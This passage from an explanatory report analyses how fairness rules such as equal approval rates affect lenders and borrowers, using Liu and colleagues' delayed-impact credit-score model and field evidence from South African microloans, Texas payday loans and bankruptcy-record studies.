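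where g_A and g_B are the groups' shares of all applicants, and u_A and u_B are the average profits on the next borrower in each group. In the example, this means the lender continues as long as the next borrowers' repayment probabilities, averaged with these weights, exceed 0.75. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) derives a similar condition for bail, in which a court detains people until the last person's chance of reoffending equals the cost it places on detention.

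With these score bands, the best common approval rate is 80% when A makes up less than a quarter of applicants, 60% when A makes up between a quarter and a half, and 55% when A makes up more than half. Two lenders with the same costs and equally accurate scores could therefore get very different results from the rule. A national lender that gets 10% of its applications from A would lend to many people in A's 0.60 band. A local lender that gets 40% of its applications from A would lend to few people in that band and would refuse many creditworthy people in B.

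Liu and colleagues show that, in general, the smaller group A is, the closer the common rate moves to the rate B would have had under a single cutoff. A small group has little effect on total profit, so the lender will accept heavy losses on that group to keep its business with the larger one. The objection to equal approval rates is therefore strongest for small minorities. Their simulations with US credit scores set the Black share at 18% and the White share at 82%, based on national population figures. A lender should instead use the shares among its own applicants.

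A profit-seeking lender also has some reason to set the common approval rate below B's original rate. With equal group sizes and a common rate of 60%, the lender refuses all 200 people in B's 0.80 band, although 160 of them would have repaid. It makes only 50 extra loans in A, of which 20 default. Most of the change is in B's lending, and the main harm is to people refused loans they could have repaid.

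At a common rate of 55%, Group A would get exactly the same loans as under the single cutoff, so the rule would cause none of A's defaults, even though A's default rate would still be higher than B's (13.6% against 7.3%). The objection that the rule burdens A with bad debts therefore applies only when the common rate is higher than A's approval rate under a single cutoff. The objection at 55% is instead that, in the original example with 4,000 applicants in B, the lender would refuse 1,000 people in B whom it had previously approved, 820 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in A would gain a loan.

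Some lenders can't choose the total number of loans because their funds are limited. The single cutoff in the original example approves 3,750 of 5,000 applicants, so a lender with money for exactly that many loans has to set the common approval rate at 75%. This moves 200 loans from B's 0.80 band to A's 0.60 band, which results in 80 more defaults in group A and 40 fewer in group B.

The number of extra defaults also depends on how much each default costs the lender. Suppose a default loses the lender 6 instead of 3, which raises its break-even repayment rate to about 86%. A single cutoff would then approve 60% of B and only 30% of A, and the most profitable common approval rate would be 55%. Group A would again get 250 extra loans, but they would go to people in its 0.80 band, of whom only 50 would default. A stricter lender has refused safer applicants, so approving more of them causes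 fewer defaults.

### Approving the wrong people

All these figures assume that the lender chooses the safest applicants in each group. A lender can equalize approval rates without doing this, as Hardt and colleagues warned. If the five-band lender approves 80% of group A at random, 236 of the 800 borrowers default instead of 175, and it loses 144 on the group instead of earning 100. If it approves the riskiest 80%, 280 default, a rate of 35%.

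A more realistic mistake would be to keep the 550 people already approved and choose the other 250 at random from those refused. About 122 of the new borrowers would then default, compared with 100 if the lender had chosen carefully. A lender might come close to this result unintentionally, because its scores may not distinguish well between applicants with thin credit files.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version called a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a company deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their failures appear to justify discrimination later. A company may also select unqualified members by accident if it picks from the group at random. The paper compares this to reports of firms that are audited on how many minority candidates they interview, and that interview enough to pass but take less care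 to find the strongest candidates.

A lender that wants to make money has good reason to avoid random selection, which costs the five-band lender 244 compared with careful selection. The danger is greater when a lender wants to satisfy a regulator cheaply, or when the staff who choose the borrowers don't bear the losses. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would miss the problem. Comparing actual default rates with those expected from borrowers at the top of each list would reveal it, but only after the loans had gone bad.

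Dwork and colleagues instead prefer the principle that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should receive similar treatment. They show that it conflicts with equal approval rates when the groups differ greatly. In their example, an advertiser shows better loan offers to people with higher credit scores, and nearly all of the protected group have low scores. To give that group an equal chance of seeing the better offers, the advertiser must treat its members like the high scorers. Under the principle, low scorers in the other group must then get the same treatment, so the advertiser has to treat everyone alike.

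The five-band lender faces the same conflict. At a common rate of 80%, it approves everyone in A's 0.60 band and refuses everyone in B's, although the two bands are equally likely to repay. Where society wants equal rates anyway, Dwork and colleagues suggest a compromise of requiring similar treatment within each group and relaxing that requirement between groups. This prevents a lender from passing over safe applicants in A for risky ones in the same group. They also give a reason to want equal rates. Without them, a hostile advertiser could replace the ordinary offer to low scorers with an insulting one and drive away most of the protected group while keeping most of its other customers.

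### Using features that have nothing to do with repayment

To set a separate cutoff for each group, the lender must know each applicant's group and use it openly. Many developers have tried to avoid this by using group membership to train a model, then withholding it when the model is in use. During training, they penalise the model for unequal approval rates, which pushes it to rely on other features that differ between the groups.

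Such features are usually easy to find. *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example that visiting Pinterest was slightly more common among women in the United States. One such feature reveals little, but a model can combine many of them to identify a person's gender quite accurately. If the features identify group membership well enough, the model can reproduce separate cutoffs without receiving the group label. Wilms and Heitz present an example of this.

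The results are worse when the features identify group membership only partly. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley showed this in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018), using invented hiring data. In the data, employers had hired people based only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and about 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair. The researchers trained a model to equalise hiring rates without giving it anyone's gender, and it began to favour long hair. Hiring rates became nearly equal, but the model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

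Nobody would knowingly use hair length to choose employees, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. They simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections, then trained models on the altered data. In the half of the applications held back for testing, the method that hid gender rejected 43 people whom an ordinary model would have accepted, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Postcode could have the same effect in lending. A safe applicant from group A who lived in a mostly B neighbourhood might lose a loan to a riskier applicant from B who lived in a mostly A neighbourhood.

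Lipton and colleagues also prove that separate cutoffs are at least as accurate as any method that hides group membership, if both methods approve the same share of each group. A lender using separate cutoffs can also ensure that nobody in A loses a loan they would otherwise have received, by never raising A's cutoff.

In a test on credit-card data from 30,000 people, an ordinary model predicted defaults with 82% accuracy. It predicted default at different rates for women and men, with the lower rate 88% of the higher. The method that hid gender reduced accuracy to 74% and made the rates slightly less equal, with the lower rate 85% of the higher. Separate cutoffs for women and men could make the rates equal at the same 74% accuracy. The method that hid gender did poorly partly because of the particular way it was trained, which relies on an approximation and doesn't guarantee accuracy.

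## Calculating what the extra loans do to borrowers' credit

When the five-band lender raised group A's approval rate to 80%, it made 250 more loans. Borrowers repaid 150 of them and defaulted on the other 100. Repaying a loan tends to raise a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so the effect on the group depends on the size of each change and on how many borrowers repay or default.

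Liu and colleagues built a model to calculate how the extra loans change borrowers' credit scores. It covers one round of lending, in which people apply, the lender decides, borrowers repay or default, and their scores change once. They kept to one round partly because other changes in the economy could outweigh the lender's decisions over longer periods.

### One round of lending

The model starts with π(x), the share of a group that has credit score x, and ρ(x), the chance that a person with that score repays. This chance rises with the score. In the basic version, ρ is the same for both groups, so two people with equal scores are equally likely to repay.

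Suppose the lender earns u₊ on a repaid loan and u₋ on a default, where u₋ is negative. Its average profit on a borrower with score x is

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

The formula for the borrower has the same form. If a score changes by c₊ points after repayment and by c₋ points after a default, the average change is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

A refused applicant's score stays where it was. (In practice a refused application can lower a score slightly, but Liu and colleagues consider this small next to the effect of a default.) The average change across the whole group, including the people the lender refuses, is

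Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where τ(x) is the share of applicants with score x whom the lender approves, and the sum runs over all scores.

In their simulation, Liu and colleagues add 75 points to a borrower's credit score for a repaid loan and subtract 150 for a default. A borrower with repayment probability p then gains 75p − 150(1 − p) points on average, or 225p − 150. This is zero when p is two thirds, the borrower's break-even point, so a loan to anyone less likely to repay lowers their score on average.

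The five-band lender's own break-even point is higher, at 75%.

Many of the results below also hold if Δ stands for some change in well-being other than credit score. A reader who thinks credit score points are a poor measure of how a default affects someone can use different numbers in the same formulas.

### Why the average rises and then falls

Liu and colleagues plot a group's average score change against its approval rate and call the result the outcome curve. The average rises quickly at low approval rates because the lender approves the safest applicants first, and nearly all of them repay. Later borrowers are riskier, so they add less. Once the marginal borrower's repayment probability falls below two thirds, every further loan lowers the average, because each new borrower is at least as risky as the one before.

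The table follows the curve for group A in the five-band example.

| Share of A approved | Repayment probability of the last borrowers approved | Average score change on their loans | Average score change across group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | +63.8 | +6.4 |
| 30% | 0.90 | +52.5 | +16.9 |
| 55% | 0.80 | +30 | +24.4 |
| 80% | 0.60 | −15 | +20.6 |
| 100% | 0.40 | −60 | +8.6 |

On the falling side of the curve, relative harm begins where it drops below its level under the lender's single cutoff. Past that point, a fairness rule leaves the group worse off than profit maximisation would. Active harm begins where the curve drops below zero, meaning that lending lowers the group's average score.

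The five-band lender's single cutoff approves 55% of group A, which happens to be where the curve peaks, so approving anyone else in the group causes relative harm. At the common approval rate of 80%, each of the 250 added loans lowers the borrower's score by 15 points on average, and group A's average gain falls from 24.4 to 20.6 points. This is relative harm but not active harm, because the group's average score still rises.

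A lender can check for active harm using only the default rate among approved borrowers. If D(b) is that rate when the lender approves a share b of the group, then with these points

Δμ = b × (75 − 225 D(b))

The average is negative only if more than a third of the group's borrowers default. In group A, 29.5% would default even if everyone got a loan, so no approval rate could do active harm.

Active harm is therefore a lenient test of a fairness rule. A lender can make many damaging loans before the group's average falls below zero, because the gains of the group's safest borrowers offset the losses. Those borrowers would also have got loans under the single cutoff, so the rule didn't cause their gains, and relative harm is the better measure of the rule's effect.

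Relative harm also depends on how strict the lender's single cutoff was. If a default costs the lender 6 instead of 3, its single cutoff approves only 30% of A, and the most profitable common approval rate is 55%. Equal approval rates then raise A's average gain from 16.9 to 24.4 points. This lender would have to approve more than 86% of A before the group was worse off than under the single cutoff. The applicants are the same in both cases, but the stricter lender had been refusing many who would have benefited.

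### What the average hides

The fall from 24.4 to 20.6 points combines gains and losses. Of the 250 extra borrowers, 150 repay and gain 75 points each, for a total of 11,250, while 100 default and lose 150 each, for a total of 15,000. Most of the extra borrowers end up with a better score than if the lender had refused them, although their average score falls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of using an average and suggest that future work look at variance and individual results.

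Group B's approval rate doesn't change in this example, so its average gain stays at 40.9 points. The difference between the two groups' gains widens from 16.5 to 20.3 points. Kozodoi and colleagues warned of this outcome, although most of the difference already existed under the single cutoff. In the model, the many people refused in A keep the same scores while B's scores rise, so the gap between the groups' scores grows even when nobody in A is worse off than before.

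If the groups are equal in size, the most profitable common approval rate is 60%, and both groups gain less than they would under a single cutoff. A's average gain falls slightly, to 23.6 points. B's falls by 6 points, to 34.9, because the lender refuses everyone in B's 0.80 band.

### When the rules help and when they harm

Liu and colleagues prove that a single cutoff does no active harm if the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. The lender approves only people it expects to profit from, so each of them is also likely enough to repay that they gain on average. Liu and colleagues think the condition is reasonable because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays.

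The condition could fail for a lender that charges very high interest. If a lender earned as much on a repaid loan as it lost on a default, it would break even at a 50% repayment rate and approve everyone in A's 0.60 band even without a fairness rule. Those loans would lower scores by 15 points on average. The result for profit-maximising lenders therefore can't be used to defend expensive credit.

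A single cutoff is also not necessarily the best policy for borrowers. When the lender's break-even repayment probability is higher than the borrower's, the lender refuses everyone between the two, although loans to these people would raise their scores on average. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use the same zone to explain how a lender can give some weight to fairness without making applicants less creditworthy. In the five-band example, the zone runs from 67% to 75% and has nobody in it, so the equal-approval rule begins to do harm with the first extra loan.

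Equal approval rates can help group A when the zone contains applicants. Liu and colleagues prove that if the single cutoff approves fewer people in A than in B, and A's curve is still rising at that point, the rule improves A's average for a range of group sizes. If A is larger than this range, the common rate may rise too little to make a difference, and if A is smaller, the rate may go too high.

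The paper's best-known result, that equal approval rates can harm a group by lending it too much, is based on the second danger. Liu and colleagues prove that the common approval rate will exceed any given rate between A's and B's rates under the single cutoff if A makes up a small enough share of applicants. The five-band lender's common rate, for instance, exceeds 60% when A makes up less than a quarter of applicants.

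The rule can do active harm only if group A is also risky enough that giving it B's current approval rate would lower its average score. A profit-seeking lender never sets the common rate above B's current rate under the single cutoff, because any further loans would lose money in both groups. The lender can therefore start by checking how many of A's borrowers would default at B's current rate. If fewer than a third would, equal approval rates can't do active harm at these point values, however small group A is. In the five-band example, 21.9% would default.

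Equal opportunity can also lead to too much lending. The five-band lender already approves 87% of the people in B who would repay. The rule requires the same rate in A, so the lender has to approve 784 people there, almost as many as under equal approval rates. A's average gain falls to 20.9 points.

Unlike equal approval rates, equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, for example when A is divided between very safe and very risky applicants. Suppose 80% of A would repay with probability 0.9 and the other 20% with probability 0.1, while 90% of B would repay with probability 0.9 and the other 10% with probability 0.6. A cutoff of 0.75 approves 80% of A and 90% of B, so A is the disadvantaged group. But it approves 97% of the people in A who would repay, compared with 93% in B, because the applicants refused in A would rarely have repaid.

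To make those two figures equal, the lender must either refuse safe applicants in A or approve risky ones in B. If A is the smaller group and a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, refusing people in A is cheaper. A's approval rate drops from 80% to about 77%, and the applicants who lose loans would have gained an average of 52.5 points each. Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal approval rates never reduces approvals in the group with the lower approval rate.

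They found that neither rule is always better for borrowers. Equal opportunity is safer in one simple case, where the groups' scores have the same distribution except that A's is shifted down, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. In that case, if lending to everyone in A with an above-average score would raise the group's average, then at some group sizes equal approval rates lower A's average score while equal opportunity raises it. At any size where equal approval rates raise A's average score, equal opportunity does too. With other distributions, these results can be reversed.

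### Scores that are too low or too high

This analysis assumes that the lender's scores are accurate. Liu and colleagues prove that a lender that underestimates group A's scores will approve fewer people in A than it would with correct scores, both under a single cutoff and under equal approval rates. The same holds for equal opportunity under a further condition. The single cutoff then stops further short of the peak, so extra loans have more room to help. The common approval rate is also lower, so it is less likely to be too high for A.

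In the five-band example, a modest error in the lender's repayment estimate would reverse the result. Suppose the people in A's 0.60 band actually repay 70% of the time. Each of the 250 extra loans then raises the borrower's credit score by 7.5 points on average, and equal approval rates increase A's average gain from 24.4 to 26.3 points. The lender still loses money on these loans because 70% is below its break-even repayment rate. If a lender's scores understate how well a group repays, that is a good argument for equal approval rates, as long as the extra borrowers actually repay more than two thirds of the time.

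The evidence that scores are too low varies by group. The argument may well apply to recent immigrants, whose scores were too low in the Federal Reserve Board's 2003 records. It is harder to apply to Black borrowers, who defaulted more often than their scores implied. The proof also covers only errors that are all in the same direction, so it doesn't apply to people with thin credit files, whose noisy scores can be too high or too low.

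Scores that are too high have the opposite effect. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) reran the model with a credit bureau that raises every score below 600 to 600. A bureau might do this to help minority applicants get loans. But when the lender's cutoff for the minority group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the lender approved people who looked creditworthy but were unlikely to repay. The change affected results more under equal approval rates than under equal opportunity.

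### The simulation with US credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the model on the Federal Reserve Board's credit-score data, including only Black applicants (18%) and non-Hispanic White applicants (82%). They let the chance of repayment at each score differ between the groups, as it does in the data. They then compared two lenders.

The first lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. Equal approval rates led this lender to approve so many Black applicants that the group's average score fell, which is active harm. The group's average rose by similar amounts under a single cutoff and under equal opportunity.

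The other lender loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of about 91%. None of the three policies did active harm with this lender. It approves fewer people in both groups, so the common approval rate stays below the level at which the Black group's average score change turns negative. Liu and colleagues say fairness rules may work better for the minority group when lenders are this cautious, because such lenders turn away many people who would benefit from a loan.

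The harm for which the paper is known therefore depends on the assumed size of the lender's loss relative to its gain. Changing the loss from four to ten times the gain makes the active harm disappear, even with the same people, scores and repayment records. Liu and colleagues' shorter 2019 version gives results only for the ratio of four, so it doesn't show this dependence.

The simulation's measure of default is another reason for caution, because it counts trouble with any account. Given the points the simulation adds for repayment and subtracts for default, active harm begins when a third of borrowers default. The Board's default rate for Black people is above that threshold when it counts any account (65.9%) and below it when it counts only new accounts (21.7%). The lower figure understates default among the borrowers an equal-rates rule would add, but the broader measure makes active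 harm much easier to find.

### Changing the points for repayment and default

The changes of 75 and −150 points are also assumptions, not estimates from credit records. Valdrighi and colleagues kept the penalty for default at 150 points and tried gains of 37.5, 75 and 150 points for repayment. They suggest that the largest gain could represent a programme for first-time borrowers, in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's score substantially. The table applies their three values to group A in the five-band example.

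| Points gained after repayment | Borrower's break-even point | A's average change, single cutoff | A's average change, equal approval rates | Effect of the rule on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | +6.6 | −2.8 | Active harm |
| 75 | 67% | +24.4 | +20.6 | Relative harm only |
| 150 | 50% | +60.0 | +67.5 | Improvement |

The lender makes the same loans in every row, and the same people repay. If a default damages a borrower's credit less than 1.5 times as much as repayment improves it, group A gains more under equal approval rates than under the single cutoff. Between 1.5 and about 3.6 times, the group still gains, but less than under the single cutoff. Above that, equal approval rates harm the group's credit. Critics therefore need a rough estimate of the true ratio to tell whether the rule does harm.

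Valdrighi and colleagues ran a simulation on the same credit-score data, with Black people as 12% of applicants and a lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. They also took 50 points off the credit score of everyone the lender refused. They had the lender give some weight to lowering the worse-off group's refusal rate, instead of requiring equal approval rates. Then they had the same people apply again with their new scores, and looked at the lender's losses and that group's refusals.

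A lender that cared only about immediate profit would set its cutoff for Black applicants at a score of about 655. When repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 37.5 points, any cutoff above about 620 was worse than some lower one that was at least as good for both the lender and borrowers and better for one of them. The same was true of any cutoff above about 580 when the gain was 75 points, and above about 550 when it was 150. The cutoff for White applicants stayed the same. So the case for lending to more Black applicants grew stronger as the gain from repayment increased, even from the lender's point of view.

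The code for the original simulation is public in Liu's *delayedimpact*, so a lender can easily replace the assumed values, such as the points or the lender's losses, with its own. Finding the right values is harder because, as Creager and colleagues point out, the model treats the chance of repayment, the score changes and the lender's profits as known, while a real lender has to estimate them. Repayment is hardest to predict among the low-scoring applicants an equal-rates rule would add, because the lender has refused most of them until now.

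Creager and colleagues measured this problem with simulated applicants. They fitted an ordinary prediction model to the records of a profit-maximising lender and used it to forecast the results of other cutoffs, but its errors were large for low cutoffs. A method that also accounted for how likely the old policy was to approve each applicant made smaller errors for both groups. It works only if the old policy was slightly random, so that a few people with low scores got loans. A lender that has always applied its cutoff strictly has no such records, and would need to approve some applicants below the cutoff to get them.

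In another test, Creager and colleagues ran an equal-opportunity policy for several rounds and introduced an error by replacing each group's repayment probabilities with the average for both groups. The forecasts of the lender's profit stayed fairly accurate, but the forecasts of each group's score change were much more sensitive to the error. A lender could therefore predict its profits well for years and still be wrong about how its loans were affecting group A.

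## Comparing the cost of a default with the cost of a refusal

In Liu and colleagues' model, a refusal does no harm, so any loan that lowers a borrower's score on average counts as worse than no loan. But a person who can't borrow for a car repair may lose a job, which a credit score doesn't record. To judge the extra loans that equal approval rates produce, a lender needs to know how borrowers near the cutoff fare compared with similar people it refuses.

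Researchers have compared these costs for a few kinds of loan, with conflicting results. In a South African experiment, marginal applicants were better off with a loan, but in Texas, payday loans made marginal applicants more likely to go bankrupt.

### How large a refusal cost would change the result

Suppose a refusal costs an applicant R points, while a repaid loan still adds 75 points and a default still takes off 150. A borrower with repayment probability p is then better off with the loan, on average, if

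75p − 150(1 − p) > −R

The borrower's break-even point is (150 − R)/225, which is two thirds when R is zero and falls as R rises. The 250 extra borrowers in group A of the five-band example lose 15 points each on average, so they are better off with the loans if a refusal would hurt them more than losing 15 points.

R should include only the ways a refusal leaves someone worse off than before they applied, such as having to sell a car. The formula already includes the missed chance to gain from a repaid loan, so adding it to R would count it twice.

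Fifteen points is a tenth of the model's penalty for a default. At these values, the extra loans do harm on balance only if a default is more than ten times as bad as a refusal. The premise that a default can be worse than a refusal does not establish a difference that large.

| Cost of a refusal, in points | Borrower's break-even point | A's average change, single cutoff | A's average change, equal approval rates |
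|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | +24.4 | +20.6 |
| 5 | 64% | +22.1 | +19.6 |
| 15 | 60% | +17.6 | +17.6 |
| 50 | 44% | +1.9 | +10.6 |

Valdrighi and colleagues assume a deduction of 50 points for a refusal, but they set it at zero when they first describe how their model applies to lending. If the deduction were more than about 54 points, even the single cutoff would lower A's average score, because it refuses 45% of the group. Liu and colleagues note that their results still hold with a deduction for refusals as long as the single cutoff doesn't lower the group's average, so above that threshold the results would no longer be guaranteed for this example.

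The comparison must also include refusals in group B. If the groups are equal in size and the lender chooses the most profitable common approval rate, it makes only 50 extra loans in A and refuses 200 people in B's 0.80 band. If each refusal counts as a loss of 50 points, the extra borrowers in A gain 1,750 points in total and the people refused in B lose 16,000. A large loss from refusal therefore supports equal approval rates only when the lender complies mainly by approving more people in A.

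A failed application lowers a real credit score by only a few points, so most of R, the penalty for a refusal, must represent harm to a person's income, work or housing. Much of the penalty for a default must also represent these harms.

### What a default costs the borrower

Under US law, a bankruptcy can stay on a credit report for up to ten years, and most other negative entries, such as missed payments, for up to seven. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) lists the limits elsewhere as three years for most negative entries in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada, and fifteen in Brazil.

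They measured how much such a record harms people by using a difference between two kinds of US bankruptcy. In Chapter 7, people give up any assets the law doesn't protect, and in return they no longer owe most of their unsecured debts. In Chapter 13, they keep most of their assets and repay part of what they owe over three to five years. Credit agencies delete a Chapter 13 record after seven years and a Chapter 7 record after ten, so the researchers could compare people whose record had just disappeared with people who still had one. They used credit files for about 300,000 people and tax records for 3.5 million.

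Deleting the record raised the average credit score by only 9 points, from 594, but it made borrowing much easier. Three years later, people's credit card limits were $1,328 higher, compared with an average limit of $2,784 before the deletion. The share with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points within a year, from 41%. The mortgage increase occurred only for records deleted between 2008 and 2011, when mortgage lenders had become strict. Before the financial crisis, subprime lenders had been willing to lend to people with poor records. A bad record therefore restricts borrowing more when lenders are cautious.

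The deletion had little effect on work. Three years later, employment had risen by only about 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out an increase of more than 0.4 points. Earnings hardly changed either, and the results were similarly small for minority workers. Many people would expect a much larger effect. In a national survey the researchers cite, 52% of Americans said employers typically use credit scores when deciding whether to offer someone a job. The researchers explain the small effect by arguing that an old bankruptcy helps predict whether someone will repay a loan, but not whether they will stay in a job.

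In Sweden, Bos, Breza and Liberman found larger effects when credit agencies deleted records of default on pawnshop loans. Employment rose by about 3 percentage points and earnings by about 7% over the next year. Dobbie and colleagues suggest the effects were larger because so few Swedes fall behind on their debts. Fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage in 2008, while about a fifth of US households were late on some debt payment in 2007. A default record is therefore a much worse sign about a Swedish job applicant than about an American one.

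The American results concern bankruptcies that are seven years old, so they probably understate the harm from a recent default. They also leave out the effect of the debt itself, which may damage a person's working life more than the record does. An earlier study by Dobbie and Song found that Chapter 13 protection raised people's employment by 6.8 percentage points and their earnings by 25.1% over five years, even though it put a bankruptcy on their credit report. Protection removes most unsecured debts and stops creditors from taking money out of wages. A lender that pursues defaulters through the courts may therefore hurt them much more than one that writes off small debts.

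### Approving refused applicants at random

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, tested how refusal affects applicants by persuading a South African lender to approve some marginal applicants at random. The lender made small, expensive loans to working people. Its standard loan for new customers lasted four months at an annual interest rate of 200%, so someone who borrowed 1,000 rand repaid 1,470. The median loan in the experiment was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income before tax.

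Between September and November 2004, about 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches. Loan officers approved 1,405 of them in the usual way and classified 705 as clearly unsuitable and 787 as marginal. For each marginal applicant, the officer received a random instruction from a computer program to approve or reject the loan, with a higher chance of approval for applicants with better credit scores. Nobody told the applicants about this step.

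The program selected 325 people for approval, but loan officers lent to only 53% of them, partly because the officers' pay depended on how well their loans performed. They also lent to 2% of the 462 people the program rejected. Since the officers presumably picked the safer applicants, comparing borrowers with non-borrowers would have overstated the loans' benefits. Karlan and Zinman instead compared everyone the program selected with everyone it rejected. The effect on people who got a loan was roughly twice as large as the differences below.

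A survey firm that knew nothing about the experiment interviewed 626 of the households 6 to 12 months later. Applicants selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to be working. Their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month and 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line, though this last result could more easily be due to chance. All the applicants had a confirmed job when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people keep their jobs. Many surveyed households said they borrowed to pay for transport, which fits this explanation.

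The gains in work and income were similar for men and women, and for poorer and better-off applicants. However, stress was about 8% higher among people selected for approval, and a combined measure of stress and depression got worse for women but not clearly for men. Innovations for Poverty Action's later summary, *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa* (2015), reports that men had fewer symptoms of depression despite feeling more stress. When Karlan and Zinman combined all the outcomes into one index, the average effect was small but positive.

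The marginal borrowers benefited as a group even though many of them defaulted. Only 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the new customers whom officers had approved normally. The company still made an estimated $32 on each marginal loan.

A lender that judged these loans only by how much they raised credit scores would have missed most of the benefit to borrowers. One and two years after the experiment, people selected for approval were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a credit score, which makes it easier to borrow. But among those with a score, the loans had no measurable effect on it. At the end of 2005, scores were slightly lower, on average, for people who were doing better on the combined index.

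The experiment is strong evidence that refusing a marginal applicant can do real harm. It is weaker evidence for equal approval rates, because the lender lowered its usual standard only slightly. If it had given all 787 marginal applicants a second chance, and officers had again lent to about half, its approval rate would have risen from about 48% to 63%. The five-band lender raises A's approval rate by 25 points by lending to people with a 60% chance of repaying. At a repayment rate of 71.5%, Liu and colleagues' model predicts an average gain of 11 points even if a refusal does the applicant no harm, so the experiment doesn't test the loans that the model predicts would be harmful.

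### Payday loans in Texas

A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower repays in a lump sum on their next payday. Skiba and Tobacman (2019), in *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, studied 145,159 people who first applied to one Texas lender between 2000 and 2004. The average loan was $279. The lender charged 18% of the amount borrowed for a loan that usually lasted two weeks, or 468% a year.

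The lender approved nearly everyone above a certain credit score and refused nearly everyone below it. People just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so any sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the loan. Skiba and Tobacman matched the applicants to court records and found that approval roughly doubled the annual rate of bankruptcy. Among the applicants closest to the cutoff, 4.95% of those above it went bankrupt within two years, compared with 3.07% of those below.

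The size of the effect is uncertain, since the estimated increase in bankruptcies ranged from 21% to 185% depending on how Skiba and Tobacman did the analysis. The loans led to about two extra bankruptcies per 100 people near the cutoff, so most borrowers did not go bankrupt because of the loan. Bankruptcy can also help people who were already in serious trouble, as the results for Chapter 13 suggest. Still, it is striking that a loan of about $300 could visibly affect bankruptcy rates.

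Skiba and Tobacman think the repeated charges used up cash that borrowers needed for other bills. According to Vanderbilt University (2008), which described an early version of the study, people whose first application was approved applied for about five more payday loans within a year than people whose first application was refused. Those who were refused became twice as likely to take out a pawn loan. If they couldn't repay it, they would lose the pawned item but owe nothing more.

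Other research also finds harm from payday loans. *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (Melzer, 2011) compared low-income households with and without payday lenders nearby. Those with access had more trouble paying their mortgage, rent and utility bills, and there was no sign that the loans relieved hardship. *Spillovers from Costly Credit* (Melzer, 2018) found that households with access were also more likely to use food assistance and to fall behind on child support. These comparisons cover everyone who lives near a lender, including people any payday lender would approve, so they are weaker evidence about marginal applicants than the Texas study is.

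Melzer's results show a weakness in how the model counts repaid loans. If a parent repays a payday lender by skipping child support, the model records a gain of 75 points, although the loan has left the family worse off. A lender therefore can't assume that everyone who repays an expensive loan has benefited from it.

However, *Regulation on the Margin* (Anders and Skiba, 2022) studied state limits on the size of online payday loans and found that larger loans may ease borrowers' credit problems. The study compared larger loans with smaller ones, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of being refused a loan.

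### Why similar loans had different effects

Both the South African and the Texan loans were very expensive, but their repayment schedules differed. A South African borrower who paid all four instalments paid interest equal to 47% of the loan and then owed nothing. A Texan who borrowed $279 and renewed the loan every two weeks would pay about $400 in charges over 16 weeks and still owe the $279.

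Repayment terms can matter a great deal even when the lender and the loan amount stay the same. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates that 66% to 80% of pawnshop borrowers who could have chosen a structured payment schedule but didn't would have saved more than 5% of the loan's value with one. The paper warns that saving money doesn't always make borrowers better off, since a fixed schedule has drawbacks of its own. But a lender about to approve riskier applicants should look at its repayment terms as well as its approval cutoff.

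R also depends on what people do after a refusal. In South Africa, most refused applicants didn't find a replacement loan, and some probably lost their jobs as a result. In Texas, many could pawn something instead. Where people have a cheaper or safer alternative, R is small and may be negative, because the refusal keeps them from taking a worse loan.

The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. Skiba and Tobacman looked at bankruptcy and couldn't tell from their court records whether a loan had helped someone keep a job. Karlan and Zinman looked at jobs, food and income, and checked for lasting debt problems only through credit scores.

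Ordinary bank loans and credit cards charge much less than either of these lenders. If borrowers can gain from a four-month loan at 200% a year, similar people would probably gain from one at 20%. The comparison with South Africa is loose, because applicants in richer countries may have more savings or other places to borrow. Still, the available evidence gives little support to the assumption that refusing people an ordinary small instalment loan leaves them no worse off.

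### Mortgages

A mortgage makes both default and refusal more serious. A borrower who defaults can lose the home, the deposit and everything they have paid off. A refused applicant usually goes on renting and can apply again later, but misses the chance to build wealth in the meantime. If house prices fall during that time, the applicant may be better off for having been refused.

Mortgage borrowers also default much less often than the extra borrowers in the five-band example. Blattner and Nelson estimated a default rate of 6.9% for marginal minority borrowers. At that rate, even if a refusal does no harm, approving such applicants does more harm than good on average only if a default is more than 13 times as bad as a repaid mortgage is good. For the extra borrowers in the five-band example, a default would only have to be more than 1.5 times as bad.

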